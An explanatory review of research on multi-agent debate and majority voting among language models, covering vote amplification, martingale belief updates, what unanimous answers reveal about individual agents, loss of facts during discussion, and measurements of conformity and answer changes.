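# Do agreed answers from language-model debates and votes reveal what each model thinks?

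## Debate, voting and four meanings of a model's view

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most systems choose each next piece of text partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. Developers use this variety by asking several models, or several copies of one model, the same question and combining the replies into one group answer. Each running copy in the group is called an agent, and two common ways to combine agents' answers are voting and multi-agent debate.

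An observer who sees only the group's answer may want to know whether each agent would have given it alone, or whether some settled on it only as part of the group. That depends on how the group reached agreement and on what it means for a language model to have a view.

### How a vote and a debate run

In a vote, each agent answers without seeing the others' replies, and the most frequent answer wins. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write the result as V(y₁, …, yₙ), where yᵢ is the answer agent i draws from its own range of possible replies and V returns the most frequent answer.

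A debate starts the same way, then adds rounds of exchange. In each round, every agent receives the question again, along with the previous round's answers from the agents it can observe, and gives a new answer. In the version that Choi and colleagues study, all agents update at once, so none sees a peer's new answer before giving its own. After the last round, the function V picks the winning answer, so a plain vote is a debate with no rounds. In some designs every agent sees all the others' answers, in others each agent sees only those of a few neighbours, and in others a central agent gathers the replies and writes the update.

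In *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, Tillmann (2025) found three main ways that multi-agent debates reach a decision: a majority vote, a ruling by a judge, and consensus, meaning that no agent disagrees with the proposed solution. Almost all systems also stop after a fixed number of rounds. Tillmann adds that papers do not always make clear whether they mean consensus or a majority, so an "agreed answer" may have the support of every agent or of three out of five.

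Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* to make answers more accurate. They mostly used three copies of one ChatGPT model and two rounds. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had proposed a different procedure in *AI safety via debate*, in which two agents, which need not agree, compete in a zero-sum game and a human judge picks the winner.

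One of the examples that Du and colleagues print is a puzzle about a cube. Each of the six faces carries a positive integer, and each corner carries the product of the three faces that meet there. The eight corner numbers add up to 1001. What do the six face numbers add up to? The options are 18, 13, 1001 and 31. In the first round the three agents answer 18, 1001 and 31. Each agent then reads the others' solutions and a prompt that ends: "Based off the opinion of other agents, can you give an updated response". In the second round all three answer 31, which is correct. (The corner products add up to the product of three sums, one for each pair of opposite faces. Since 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, those sums are 7, 11 and 13, and the total is 31.)

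A vote on the first answers would have been a three-way tie. The debate ended in unanimity, but the final answers alone don't show which agent had started at 31, or whether the other two had redone the calculation or copied that answer. Agents also don't always adopt a peer's answer immediately. In another of these examples, about gems in a treasure chest, one agent began at 225 and read a peer's correct answer of 595. It then changed its answer to 560, and gave 595 only in the next round, saying it agreed with the peer.

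Papers number the rounds differently. Du and colleagues count the first answers as round 1. Choi and colleagues count them as round 0, so peers can first influence answers in round 1.

### Four things that "view" can mean

Suppose the observer now asks what the agent that began at 18 "really thought". At least four different measurements could serve as a reply.

The model's disposition is the proportion of times it gives each answer to a question over many runs and several wordings, with no peers present, so a single run cannot show it. The first answer is what one agent replies in one run before it sees any peer's reply, so it is a single sample from that distribution. The private answer is what the agent replies after the experimenter tells it that no other participant will see the reply. The internal representation is information that researchers can decode from the model's activations,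 the numbers its network computes while it processes text, whether or not the model ever states that information. Researchers usually decode it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property from the activations.

An invented case shows how these meanings can give different answers. A town has money for one project: a clinic, a library, a bus line or a park. A model asked alone 100 times, in several wordings, picks the clinic 60 times, the library 25, the bus line 10 and the park 5. In one debate, an agent running this model starts with the library, as it would about one time in four. Its two peers argue for the park, and by the last round the agent publicly chooses the park too. When told that nobody else will read its reply, it names the bus line. A probe trained to identify the favoured option from the model's activations returns the park.

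Four researchers could each report something different about this agent. The first compared its first and last public answers and reports that it changed from the library to the park. The second asked it in private and reports that it withheld its answer from the group. The third used the probe and reports that the agent did come to favour the park. The fourth ran the 100 solo trials and reports that the agent's opening position was already untypical of the model.

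There is evidence for at least one of these gaps. A model playing Aristotle will deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes and behavioural tests to see whether taking on such a role changes anything besides the model's statements. Roles induced by a prompt, by examples in the prompt or by ordinary fine-tuning changed the statements but had little effect on the model's internal representation of what is true. Some other kinds of training did shift that representation, in one case broadly. Debate might show the same pattern as role-playing prompts because it also works through the prompt, though the study tested assigned characters and not pressure from peers.

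### Whether a model has a single view

All four meanings assume that something holds the view. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that the model as a whole does not. Language models learn from text by many authors who contradict one another. To predict how a document continues, a model has to infer what sort of author is writing it and continue as that author would.

Andreas illustrated the argument with a toy encyclopedia. A-type authors accept one set of propositions, B-type authors accept a different set, and O-type authors accept both sets, contradictions included. Each article has one author, and nothing in the text identifies the author's type. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles, each with ten propositions, and then had it generate more. Of the generated articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author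 and 36% only with an O-type author. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for A-type articles, the network wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time.

On Andreas's account, there is no answer to the question of what this network believes about a proposition that only some of the authors accept. One can ask what the network will write partway through an A-type article, but there is no reason to expect the network as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition.

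That experiment used a tiny network trained only to predict text. Today's chat models are trained further to behave as a helpful assistant, which weakens the argument somewhat. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, hypothesizes that such characters occupy stable regions in a space of possible personas, each region with a coherent set of dispositions. If so, "the model's view" could reasonably mean the Assistant's view. But many debate systems prompt the model to take a role such as critic, judge or programmer, and the answer then comes from the model in that role.

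Several researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 whether the Assistant gives the same answers however it is asked. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reported the most sceptical results, in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the presentation, for example by reversing the order of the answer options or by having the model reply with an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, such changes often shifted the answers by an average of more than 0.114, which was the standard deviation between the human answers of different countries.

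Khan and colleagues also revisited an earlier finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. On a four-point scale that forced a choice between countries, GPT-4o again ranked them. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in every comparison, for all 11 countries. Debates and votes often use multiple-choice questions, and leaving out a neutral option can produce a preference that the same model does not express when it has one.

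Wording also matters. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues, using three paraphrases for each issue. Every model reversed its stance at least once. Their table marks a reversal in 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. The small model Mistral-7B had 11 of these, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 had one each. These figures probably overstate the effect of wording, because the researchers collected only one reply per paraphrase, at a setting that makes replies fairly random. Some of the reversals might have appeared even if they had repeated the same sentence.

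Two tests that did include repetition suggest that a question's wording or format affects answers beyond the variation between repeats. Both used questions with known answers, so they tested knowledge and reasoning, not opinion. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gave four models seven equivalent formulations of each question and sampled five answers to each formulation. In 11 of 12 settings, answers to different formulations differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same one. For Qwen-3 8B on a test of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% across formulations and 6.6% across repeats. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) kept the wording of 60 reasoning questions and changed the labels or order of the options. New labels changed the answer 6.7 percentage points more often than a plain repeat did, and a new order changed it 8.2 points more often.

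On political questions, the size of such effects can depend on the answer format. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested loaded terminology and loaded premises on ten models. Terminology had the larger effect in multiple choice for nine of the ten, while premises had the larger effect in open text for eight. Answers can also vary with language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular ideology questionnaire, in English, Spanish and French, with four repetitions. In four or five of the ten pairs of models, the two models' order on a given axis reversed between English and another language. Some of the reversals were between models with nearly equal scores.

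### A spread of answers can still be a disposition

There may still be something to measure. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, a study of 43 models that they revised in 2026, accept the sceptics' main point. They describe a model as having a family of response distributions, which depend on role, instructions and other choices, rather than a single latent ideology. They then measured how much those choices matter using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When they repeated the same prompt to a model in the role of a voter, legislator or judge, the median kappa was above 0.95. On the survey questions, the average kappa was 0.77 when they reworded the voter instruction, 0.72 when they removed the role, and 0.62 when they asked the model to answer as a language model. These three averages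 leave out models that mostly refused under one of the variants. Models varied a good deal: under rewording, GPT-4o scored 0.96 and the very small Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.47.

A model's answers vary within limits, and an experimenter can separate part of that variation from the model's disposition. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, did this with 1.1 million replies from eight recent models, in six languages, to questions about up to 105 short moral stories. They asked every question in two opposite wordings, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?". Let p be the share of replies that judge the act wrong when the question uses "wrong", and q the share that judge it wrong when the question uses "right". The judgment score is the average, (p + q)/2, and the wording bias is half the difference, (p − q)/2. If a model judges an act wrong in 80%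 of replies to the first wording and 60% of replies to the second, its score is 0.70 and its wording bias is 0.10, so using either wording alone would have put the score off by 0.10.

Scored this way, a model's judgments across the stories were much the same whether it answered in a free sentence, with a verdict word or with a letter, with median correlations of at least 0.90. Part of that agreement arises because every model condemns the worst acts and accepts the harmless ones. After Huang and colleagues removed what the models had in common, the median correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. They also checked whether a model's judgments were more like its own in another language than like those of other models. This held for 39 of 48 combinations of model and language when the models answered by letter, against about 5 expected by chance, but for only 15 when they answered in free sentences.

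A fixed rule for reading the opening "yes" or "no" worked poorly for one format, negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The rule's readings correlated at only 0.67 with the judgments in the full sentences, because the meaning of "yes" had changed while the judgment stayed the same. Anyone who counts one-word votes in a debate could make the same mistake.

These results conflict less with those of Khan and colleagues than they appear to, because Khan and colleagues show that a single format can mislead by a wide margin, whereas Huang and colleagues average over wordings and option orders before comparing anything. A model's scores can also shift up or down together while the correlation stays high, which may be enough to reorder models with similar scores. A model therefore seems to have a measurable disposition on many questions, provided that the researcher states the role,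 language and set of wordings to which it applies.

In a debate, the prompt fixes the wording of the question, the list of options and any assigned role. The relevant disposition for judging an agent's behaviour is therefore the spread of answers the same model gives when it answers that prompt alone many times. A researcher who instead compares the agreed answer with the model's replies to a differently worded survey may mistake an effect of the wording for the influence of the other agents.

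## What a vote or shared answer says about its members

Suppose a model answers the same prompt many times on its own, giving A in 60% of runs and B in 40%. If five copies answer independently and only the majority answer is reported, that answer will be A about 68% of the time. With 25 copies it will be A about 85% of the time, and with 101 copies about 98%.

In every one of these polls, each copy of the model answers A in 60% of runs and B in 40%, but a system that takes the majority answer from 101 copies returns A almost every time.

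### The winner and the tally

The tally provides much of the information that is lost when only the winner is reported. If 101 copies split 61 to 40 for A, an observer can estimate the model's share for A at about 60%, give or take ten percentage points. Someone told only that A won learns little more than that the share is probably above half. If this person considered every share from 0% to 100% equally likely before the poll, the win raises their best estimate from 50% to about 75%, whether the true share is 60% or 95%.

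When five copies vote, knowing only the winner gives a best estimate of 71% for the disposition. Knowing the tally changes the estimate to 57% for a 3–2 vote and 86% for a 5–0 vote. Polling more copies therefore makes the tally a much better guide to the disposition, but knowing only the winner remains about as uninformative as before.

A vote tally is harder to interpret when the voters are different models. Five copies of one model that each choose A 60% of the time and B otherwise give A three votes on average. So does a mixed group in which three models always answer A and two always answer B. The mixed group votes 3–2 for A every time, while the copies' votes can range from 5–0 to 0–5. A single 3–2 result fits both groups, but an observer can tell them apart by repeating the poll and recording each model's vote.

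### What the voting theorem adds

Choi and colleagues proved a general version of this amplification. In their model, an agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. To reply, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those numbers as its parameters (this is a standard way to generate random probabilities that add up to 1). It then draws an answer using these probabilities. Averaged over both draws, the chance of an answer is its number divided by the total, so an agent with belief (3, 2) over answers A and B answers A 60% of the time.

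Let N be the number of agents, K the number of options and Δ the gap between the chances of the two likeliest answers. If N is greater than K/Δ², the likeliest answer wins the vote with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

This guarantee is loose. For the 60/40 model, K is 2 and Δ is 0.2, so the formula applies only above 50 agents. At 101 agents, it gives a minimum win rate of 16%, while the true rate is 98%. A separate bound for answers with more than half the probability, 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²), gives a tighter minimum of 87%. The theorem is more useful for showing that, with enough agents, the most likely answer almost always wins, even if its probability is well below half.

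Choi and colleagues assume that a model's most likely answer is correct, but the arithmetic also holds when that answer is wrong. In that case, polling more copies of the model makes the group more likely to be wrong.

### Why debate can leave the average belief unchanged

In the same model, an agent updates its belief during debate by counting the previous round's answers, including its own, and adding one to the matching number for each. Five identical agents with belief (3, 2) each start with a 60% chance of answering A. If four of them answer A and one answers B, each moves to (7, 3), or a 70% chance of A. If only two answer A, each moves to (5, 5), or 50%. On average three answer A, which gives (6, 4), so the chance is still 60%.

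Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the current one, whatever has happened so far. Choi and colleagues proved that an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale whenever that belief equals the average belief of the agents the agent observes. The new counts then arrive, on average, in the same proportion as the old ones, so the expected belief stays the same. Identical agents that all see one another meet this condition, and so do agents that see only themselves.

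In other arrangements, an agent's expected belief can change from one round to the next. Choi and colleagues describe three agents in a line, where the middle one sees both ends and each end sees only the middle. All three start with a 50% belief in the correct answer, and only the agent at one end answers correctly. After the update, that agent's belief is 50%, the middle agent's is 40% and the other end's is 25%. The middle agent is slightly above the three agents' average of about 38%, so its expected belief falls in the next round. If agents differ but all see one another, and their beliefs have equal totals, the group's average stays constant even though individual beliefs can change.

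A vote on first answers also cannot reveal how strongly each agent is influenced by its peers. In the model, an agent with belief (30, 20) answers A 60% of the time when asked alone, and so does an agent with belief (3, 2). After both see four votes for A and one for B, the first answers A 62% of the time and the second 70%.

Even if the average belief across debates stays at 60%, beliefs can move far from 60% in any one debate. Debate can also produce worse group answers than voting without making the average agent any worse, because it makes the agents' answers less independent. If five agents copy one another until they all agree, and the average stays at 60%, they end on A in 60% of debates, whereas a vote on their independent first answers would have given A in 68%.

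### The seven-benchmark comparison

To test this, Choi and colleagues gave groups of five agents seven benchmarks ranging from arithmetic and formal logic to medicine and common sense. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, voting on the agents' first answers averaged 0.769 accuracy. The best of nine debate variants averaged 0.738, and a single agent averaged 0.721. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.724, 0.699 and 0.620.

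The Qwen gap comes entirely from the two mathematical benchmarks. On arithmetic, voting scored 0.99 and the best overall debate variant scored 0.76. On the five benchmarks without calculation, that debate variant averaged about 0.70 and voting about 0.69. Llama still did better with voting on those five, by about 1.5 percentage points. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, voting and debate differed by at most two points.

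The scoring method can also determine whether voting or debate does better. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Choi and colleagues told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, and voting scored 0.94 while debate scored 0.89. When they extracted answers using an earlier study's method, debate scored 0.75 and voting 0.67. Some of the benefit that earlier work credited to debate may have come from replies that were easier to parse.

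The evidence for the martingale is mixed. The agents' average accuracy stayed mostly flat after the first debate round. On medicine, for example, Qwen agents scored 0.802 in both round 1 and round 5. But on formal logic they fell from 0.494 to 0.405, which looks like a real decline. The table also begins at round 1. If that means after one exchange, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the table leaves out the step where the largest change may have occurred. On arithmetic, a single agent working alone scored 0.81, while Qwen agents averaged 0.54 in round 1.

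In a more direct test on formal logic, Choi and colleagues reran the next debate round five times from the same state and compared the average accuracy afterward with the accuracy before the round. The differences were about one percentage point or less for Llama and about one to two points for Qwen. This supports the martingale as an approximation for short debates, at least in the sparsely connected groups used in this test.

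### Changing the rules of the exchange

Later work tried to make debate drift towards the truth on purpose. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, studied two changes.

One of them affects only the starting answers. The system draws ten answers instead of five and keeps the set of five with the most distinct options. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one starting answer was correct from 0.79 to 0.91. The updates that follow are still a martingale.

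This selection distorts the evidence for an observer who wants to know how the model tends to answer, because the debate's opening positions are no longer a fair sample of what the model says alone. If a model answers B only 10% of the time, five ordinary draws include at least one B in 41% of cases. With ten draws, that rises to 65%, and the selection rule then keeps the B.

In the other change, each agent states its confidence from 0 to 10. Zhu and colleagues trained the models to give scores that match their accuracy and to consider their peers' scores. They proved that if more confident answers are more often correct, and agents give them more weight, the expected belief in the correct answer never falls over the rounds and can rise. Across two models and eight test sets, the two changes together beat voting by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points. However, Zhu and colleagues note that language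 models often express high confidence when they are wrong, and the proof does not apply if confidence is a poor guide to correctness.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar upward drift by adding a "private critique" to the model of Choi and colleagues. This critique is an agent's own assessment of the debate so far, and training makes it favour the correct answer.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, replaced the equal exchange with a leader that answers first. If the probabilities the leader gave to the words of its answer suggest that it was unsure, it consults one peer at a time and revises. Otherwise, the system returns the leader's answer without consulting any peers.

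Each of these designs changes what can be inferred about the members from the final answer. After a confidence-weighted debate, the agents may agree on A because one confident agent started there. In the leader's system, the answer may carry no information about the peers, because they never saw the question. Simple rules can have this effect too. Choi and colleagues tried a variant in which each agent adopts the previous round's majority answer with a probability of 30%. In two-round debates, this raised Qwen's average from 0.733 to 0.763, still just below the vote, by making agents report an answer they had not generated themselves.

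### Working back from a unanimous answer

If five agents each start with answer A or B and all end on A, the agreed answer doesn't show how many started with A unless the observer assumes something about how agents change their answers.

One simple assumption is that agents copy each other at random. In the voter model, a standard model of how opinions spread, one randomly chosen agent at a time adopts the answer of another randomly chosen agent, until all agree. At every step, answer A is as likely to gain a supporter as to lose one, so its expected share of the agents never changes. Since the process can end only with A at 0% or 100%, the chance that it ends at 100% must equal A's share at the start. If two of five agents begin with A, A wins 40% of the time. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) showed that a more general model of language-model agents reduces to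 the voter model when agents copy outright.

A different assumption is that every agent adopts the answer most of the group currently holds. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that in majority-rule models with odd-sized groups, the population ends up on whichever side began with more than half. With five agents that all see the whole group, this takes one step and doesn't depend on chance.

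Suppose the observer considers every starting count for A, from 0 to 5, equally likely. This would be true for five copies of one model if its disposition to choose A were equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Under random copying, the chance of ending on A is 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 or 1, depending on the starting count. Dividing each chance by their sum, 3, gives the probability of each starting count once A has won. Under majority rule, counts of 3, 4 and 5 always lead to A, so they stay equally likely.

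| Agents that began with A | Probability after agreement on A, random copying | Probability after agreement on A, majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 7% | 0% |
| 2 | 13% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 33% |
| 4 | 27% | 33% |
| 5 | 33% | 33% |

If five agents copy one another at random and all end on A, there is a 20% chance that most of them began against A, and a 73% chance that a given agent began with A. Under majority rule, there is no chance that most began against A, and the chance that a given agent began with A is 80%. That chance was 50% before the debate, so the agreed answer is informative under either rule. Even so, the chance that all five agents began with A is only one in three.

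These figures depend on what the observer knew beforehand. An observer who knows that the agents are copies of the 60/40 model already gives each one a 60% chance of having started with A. Learning that they all ended on A raises this only to 68% under random copying and 72% under majority rule. The observer therefore learns most about each first answer from the model's disposition, and only a little more from the debate's outcome.

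### What repeated debates can recover

An observer who can rerun the debate may learn more about the starting answers, depending on the rule. Suppose three agents start with A and two with B in every rerun. Under random copying, A wins 60% of the reruns, which matches its initial share, and about 400 reruns would measure that share to within five percentage points. Under majority rule, A wins every rerun, as it would from a start of 4–1 or 5–0, so even many reruns show only which answer started with more agents.

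If the agents instead draw new first answers for each debate, A's win rate under random copying equals the model's disposition, whatever the group size. Majority rule amplifies the disposition, so five copies of the 60/40 model choose A in 68% of debates. An observer who knows the rule and the group size can calculate the disposition from the win rate, but this becomes impractical in large groups. With 101 copies, dispositions of 65% and 70% both give A a win rate of about 99.9% or higher, and telling them apart would take thousands of debates.

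Copying need not be perfectly neutral either. In Tanaka's model, a listener moves only part of the way towards each answer it hears, and a speaker may have a slight bias towards one option. For two options and an evenly split start, the chance that A wins is approximately

1/(1 + exp(−mNh/α)),

where N is the number of agents, m the number of answers that a speaker sends at a time, h the bias and α the fraction of the way that a listener moves. Suppose the bias makes an evenly split speaker say A 50.5% of the time (h = 0.02), speakers send one answer at a time, and listeners move a fifth of the way. Ten agents then end on A in about 73% of runs, and 50 agents in about 99%. So a large group that reaches agreement through conversation can hide a nearly even split in the same way as a large vote.

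Tanaka found this pattern in GPT-4o agents that had to agree on a name for an object, with "Dog" and "Cat" as the options. Groups of 8 varied from run to run, but groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat". In further tests with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the time to reach agreement grew roughly with the square of the group size, as the model predicts. These agents exchanged only labels, and there was no right answer. Agents in a debate also read each other's arguments, so neither random copying nor majority rule is likely to describe their behavior exactly.

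### One answer, several reasons

Agents in a debate usually explain their answers, and two agents that give the same answer may contradict each other in their explanations. Wang and Yang (2026) illustrate this in *The Consistency Illusion* with a question about which drug to give first for an abnormally slow heartbeat. Three agents all correctly answer atropine. One says that it stimulates the heart's beta-1 receptors, another that it blocks M2 muscarinic receptors, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme that breaks down a neurotransmitter. The second explanation is correct, so the other two agents have the right answer for a wrong reason.

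Wang and Yang built a set of metrics called CARA to measure how common such mismatches are. The metrics apply only to agents that gave the winning answer, and only when there are at least two such agents. A program splits each agent's explanation into steps and pairs every step with its closest match in another agent's explanation. It then calculates how similar the paired steps are in meaning and what fraction of the pairs a separate language model flags as contradictions.

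Wang and Yang ran one-round debates among three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B on two sets of medical questions. On MedThink-Bench, the agents contradicted each other less after the debate, with the contradiction rate falling from 0.144 to 0.054, but the average similarity of their explanations also fell, from 0.801 to 0.769. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion.

Several things weaken the result. On MedQA, a set of four-option exam questions, similarity fell only from 0.801 to 0.787, and debate had no clear effect on the score that combines both measures. In each set, no two agents agreed after debate on about 15% of the questions, so those questions were left out of the calculation. When Wang and Yang counted every missing question as a complete contradiction, the fall in contradictions became a rise on both sets. The combined score passed their version of this check, but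 this was an easy check because treating the missing questions as badly aligned pushes the score in the direction they were arguing for. Three medically trained annotators rated 50 pairs of explanations, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the similarity score, at 0.31.

Wang and Yang sorted the 50 cases on MedThink-Bench in which the group answer was correct but the agents' explanations were least similar. In 18, the agents reasoned in different but compatible ways. In 15, one explanation was much more detailed than the other, and in only one did the agents rely on conflicting facts. In another 15, an agent adopted the majority answer and gave no reasoning steps. These 15 are the most troubling for a reader who wants to know what an agent thinks, because the agent counts towards the consensus but gives no reasoning to check.

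The instructions also affect which reasons agents give. Wang and Yang tried a prompt that made each agent state a claim, support it with a named medical fact and say whether it agreed with a specific claim by a peer. With this prompt, similarity rose during the debate from 0.836 to 0.914. Among the 50 least aligned cases, the number with conflicting facts rose from 1 to 15, perhaps because vague explanations had hidden the conflicts before. Group accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower than in ordinary debate, a difference small enough to be chance.

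### Facts that drop out as agents agree

An agreed answer may also rest on less evidence than the agents had at the start. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured this on 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 questions about news stories. They chose dilemmas on which human judges had not reached a consensus and news topics likely to divide people. GPT-5 split the background of each case into short factual statements and marked those whose omission could change how someone judges the case. Each agent received some of these statements and an assigned starting position, yes or no. The agents then discussed the case for three rounds, and another model recorded which facts still appeared in their replies.

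Before the discussion, nearly all the critical facts appeared somewhere in the group's replies. By the third round, between 22% and 72% of them were missing, depending on the model, the type of question and which agents could read each other's replies. Over the same rounds, GPT-4.1 agents moved towards a shared position. Some loss would happen even without discussion, since a model asked to restate its view tends to shorten it. To check this, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 agents revise their replies to the news questions three times without contact. These agents lost 19% of the critical facts, compared with 68% when all the agents could read each other's replies.

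The measure counts what agents write, so a missing fact may still have influenced an agent that no longer mentions it. Leaving it out may also have been reasonable. Human checkers agreed with about 77% of the labels that marked facts as critical or not. But the loss limits what an outside reader can learn. When GPT-5 was shown only the facts that at least one agent still mentioned after three rounds, it judged them to be a misleading picture of the case in 65% of the moral dilemmas and 58% of the news questions.

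The agents were copies of one model, and the prompt assigned them opposing positions. Their disagreement may have vanished because they dropped positions the model would not have taken by itself. Wan and colleagues asked each model the same questions directly and compared its answers with the group's final majority. The two matched in 59% to 76% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. The model's own leaning therefore seems to persist to some extent despite the assigned positions, but using the group's answer to infer the model's direct answer would be wrong in 24% to 41% of cases.

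A group that mixed models kept only slightly more facts than the average single-model group. The mixed group, made up of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, kept 60% of the critical facts on the news questions. Groups that used only one of these models kept 32%, 65% and 72% when every agent could see the others, an average of about 56%. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved much more of the disagreement, but they dropped facts at nearly the same rate as without that instruction.

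## Why agents change their answers in debate

A debate transcript may show that an agent changed its answer, but not whether the other agents caused the change. A language model sometimes changes its answer when it receives the same question again along with that answer, even if nobody has disagreed with it. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens and separated it from changes that appear only when an agent sees its peers' answers or reads their reasoning.

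### The same agent under three conditions

Hao and colleagues gave five agents, all copies of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The agents disagreed on 1,048 questions, even though the researchers had set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, to zero. Eight of these had no later data, which left 1,040 questions with five agents each, or 5,200 cases to follow.

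In each case, the agent answered again in three separate calls, each starting from the same first answer. One prompt contained only the question, the agent's previous answer and a request to reconsider. Another also listed the four peers' answers, and the third added the peers' reasoning. Hao and colleagues then sorted the cases by the least information the agent had when it changed its answer.

| What the agent did | Cases | Share | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
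|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed with no peers in the prompt | 1,923 | 37.0% | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only after seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only after seeing the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% | 146 | 166 | 175 |
| Some other pattern | 143 | 2.7% | | | |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% | | | |

Hao and colleagues call the 960 cases in the second row strict conformity. These make up 18.5% of all cases, but the paper gives a rate of 29.3% because it excludes the 1,923 cases in which the agent changed its answer when re-asked alone. In those cases, it is unclear whether peers would have changed the agent's answer. The agent kept its answer when re-asked alone in the remaining 3,277 cases, and 960 is 29.3% of that total.

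Simply comparing answers before and after would have given a much higher figure. Agents changed their answers in 2,436 cases (47%) when the prompt listed their peers' answers, but in 1,342 of those cases the agent also changed its answer without seeing its peers' answers.

### How much of the change is chance

Hao and colleagues re-asked each agent alone only once, so some of the cases they count as conformity may be random variation. An agent that chose between two answers by coin toss on every call, whatever the prompt, would change its answer half the time when re-asked alone. A quarter of the time, it would keep its answer when re-asked alone but change it when shown its peers' answers. If a peer had given the other answer, which is likely among copies of one model, the case would count as strict conformity even though the peers had no effect.

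In the published counts, the agent changed its answer only after seeing the peers' answers in 1,094 cases, and only when re-asked alone in 581. These numbers should be about equal if the peers' answers made no difference. The gap of 513 cases, about 10% of the total, is a rough estimate of the net effect of showing the answers. Peers may have changed more answers than that, because a peer that shares an agent's answer can also keep the agent from changing it.

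A test in which Hao and colleagues chose the peers' answers themselves gives firmer evidence of peer influence. They took 250 questions on which an agent had started with a wrong answer and kept it when asked again alone. When none of the four peers gave the correct answer, 5.6% of the agents switched to it. That share rose to 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The agents' starting answers were the same each time, so the peers' answers must explain most of the difference.

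In the ordinary debates, too, an agent's response depended on how many peers shared its first answer. Among agents that started with the correct answer and kept it when re-asked alone, 96% of those whose answer no peer shared adopted a peer's wrong answer after reading the full reasoning. The rate was 61% when one peer shared the answer, 25% with two and 6.5% with three. If each agent had copied one of its four peers at random, the rates would have been 100%, 75%, 50% and 25%. GPT-4o agents therefore behaved more like followers of the majority than like random copiers. An agent that starts in the majority usually ends with its first answer, but one that starts alone rarely does.

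### Corrections, new errors and different models

Agents that followed their peers' answers without seeing the reasoning corrected slightly more errors (349) than they introduced (295). Reconsidering alone gave a better ratio, with 727 errors corrected and 452 introduced. Agents that changed their answers only after reading their peers' reasoning introduced slightly more errors than they corrected. Among agents that started wrong and kept their answer when re-asked alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer.

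The effect on the group's answer was small. Across all 4,900 questions, a vote on the agents' first answers was right 76.2% of the time. This rose to 77.4% whether the agents reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning, though the latter meant processing 57% more text. This fits the earlier finding by Choi and colleagues that most of the apparent gain from debate comes from voting.

On these contested questions, an agent's second answer matched its first in 63% of cases without peers and in 49% of cases after it saw its peers' full reasoning. An observer who assumed that the second answer after debate was the same as the first would therefore be wrong about half the time. Much of that error would remain even if the agents never communicated, since they changed their answers in 37% of cases without peers.

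These figures are for GPT-4o and don't carry over to other models. On the same test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer without peers in only 12% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 74%. Their strict conformity rates were about 22% and 39%, respectively. Showing Qwen3-Plus the peers' answers reduced its share of changed answers from 74% to 48%. Hao and colleagues suggest that this model is very unstable when prompted to reconsider, and that the peers' answers narrow the range of its replies. Someone who compared only its answers before and after it saw the peers' answers would wrongly attribute the changes to the peers, whose answers made changes less common.

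The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model changes its answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Debate prompts usually contain such a request, so a researcher who wants to estimate how many changes the peers caused needs a control run with the same model and wording but no peers.

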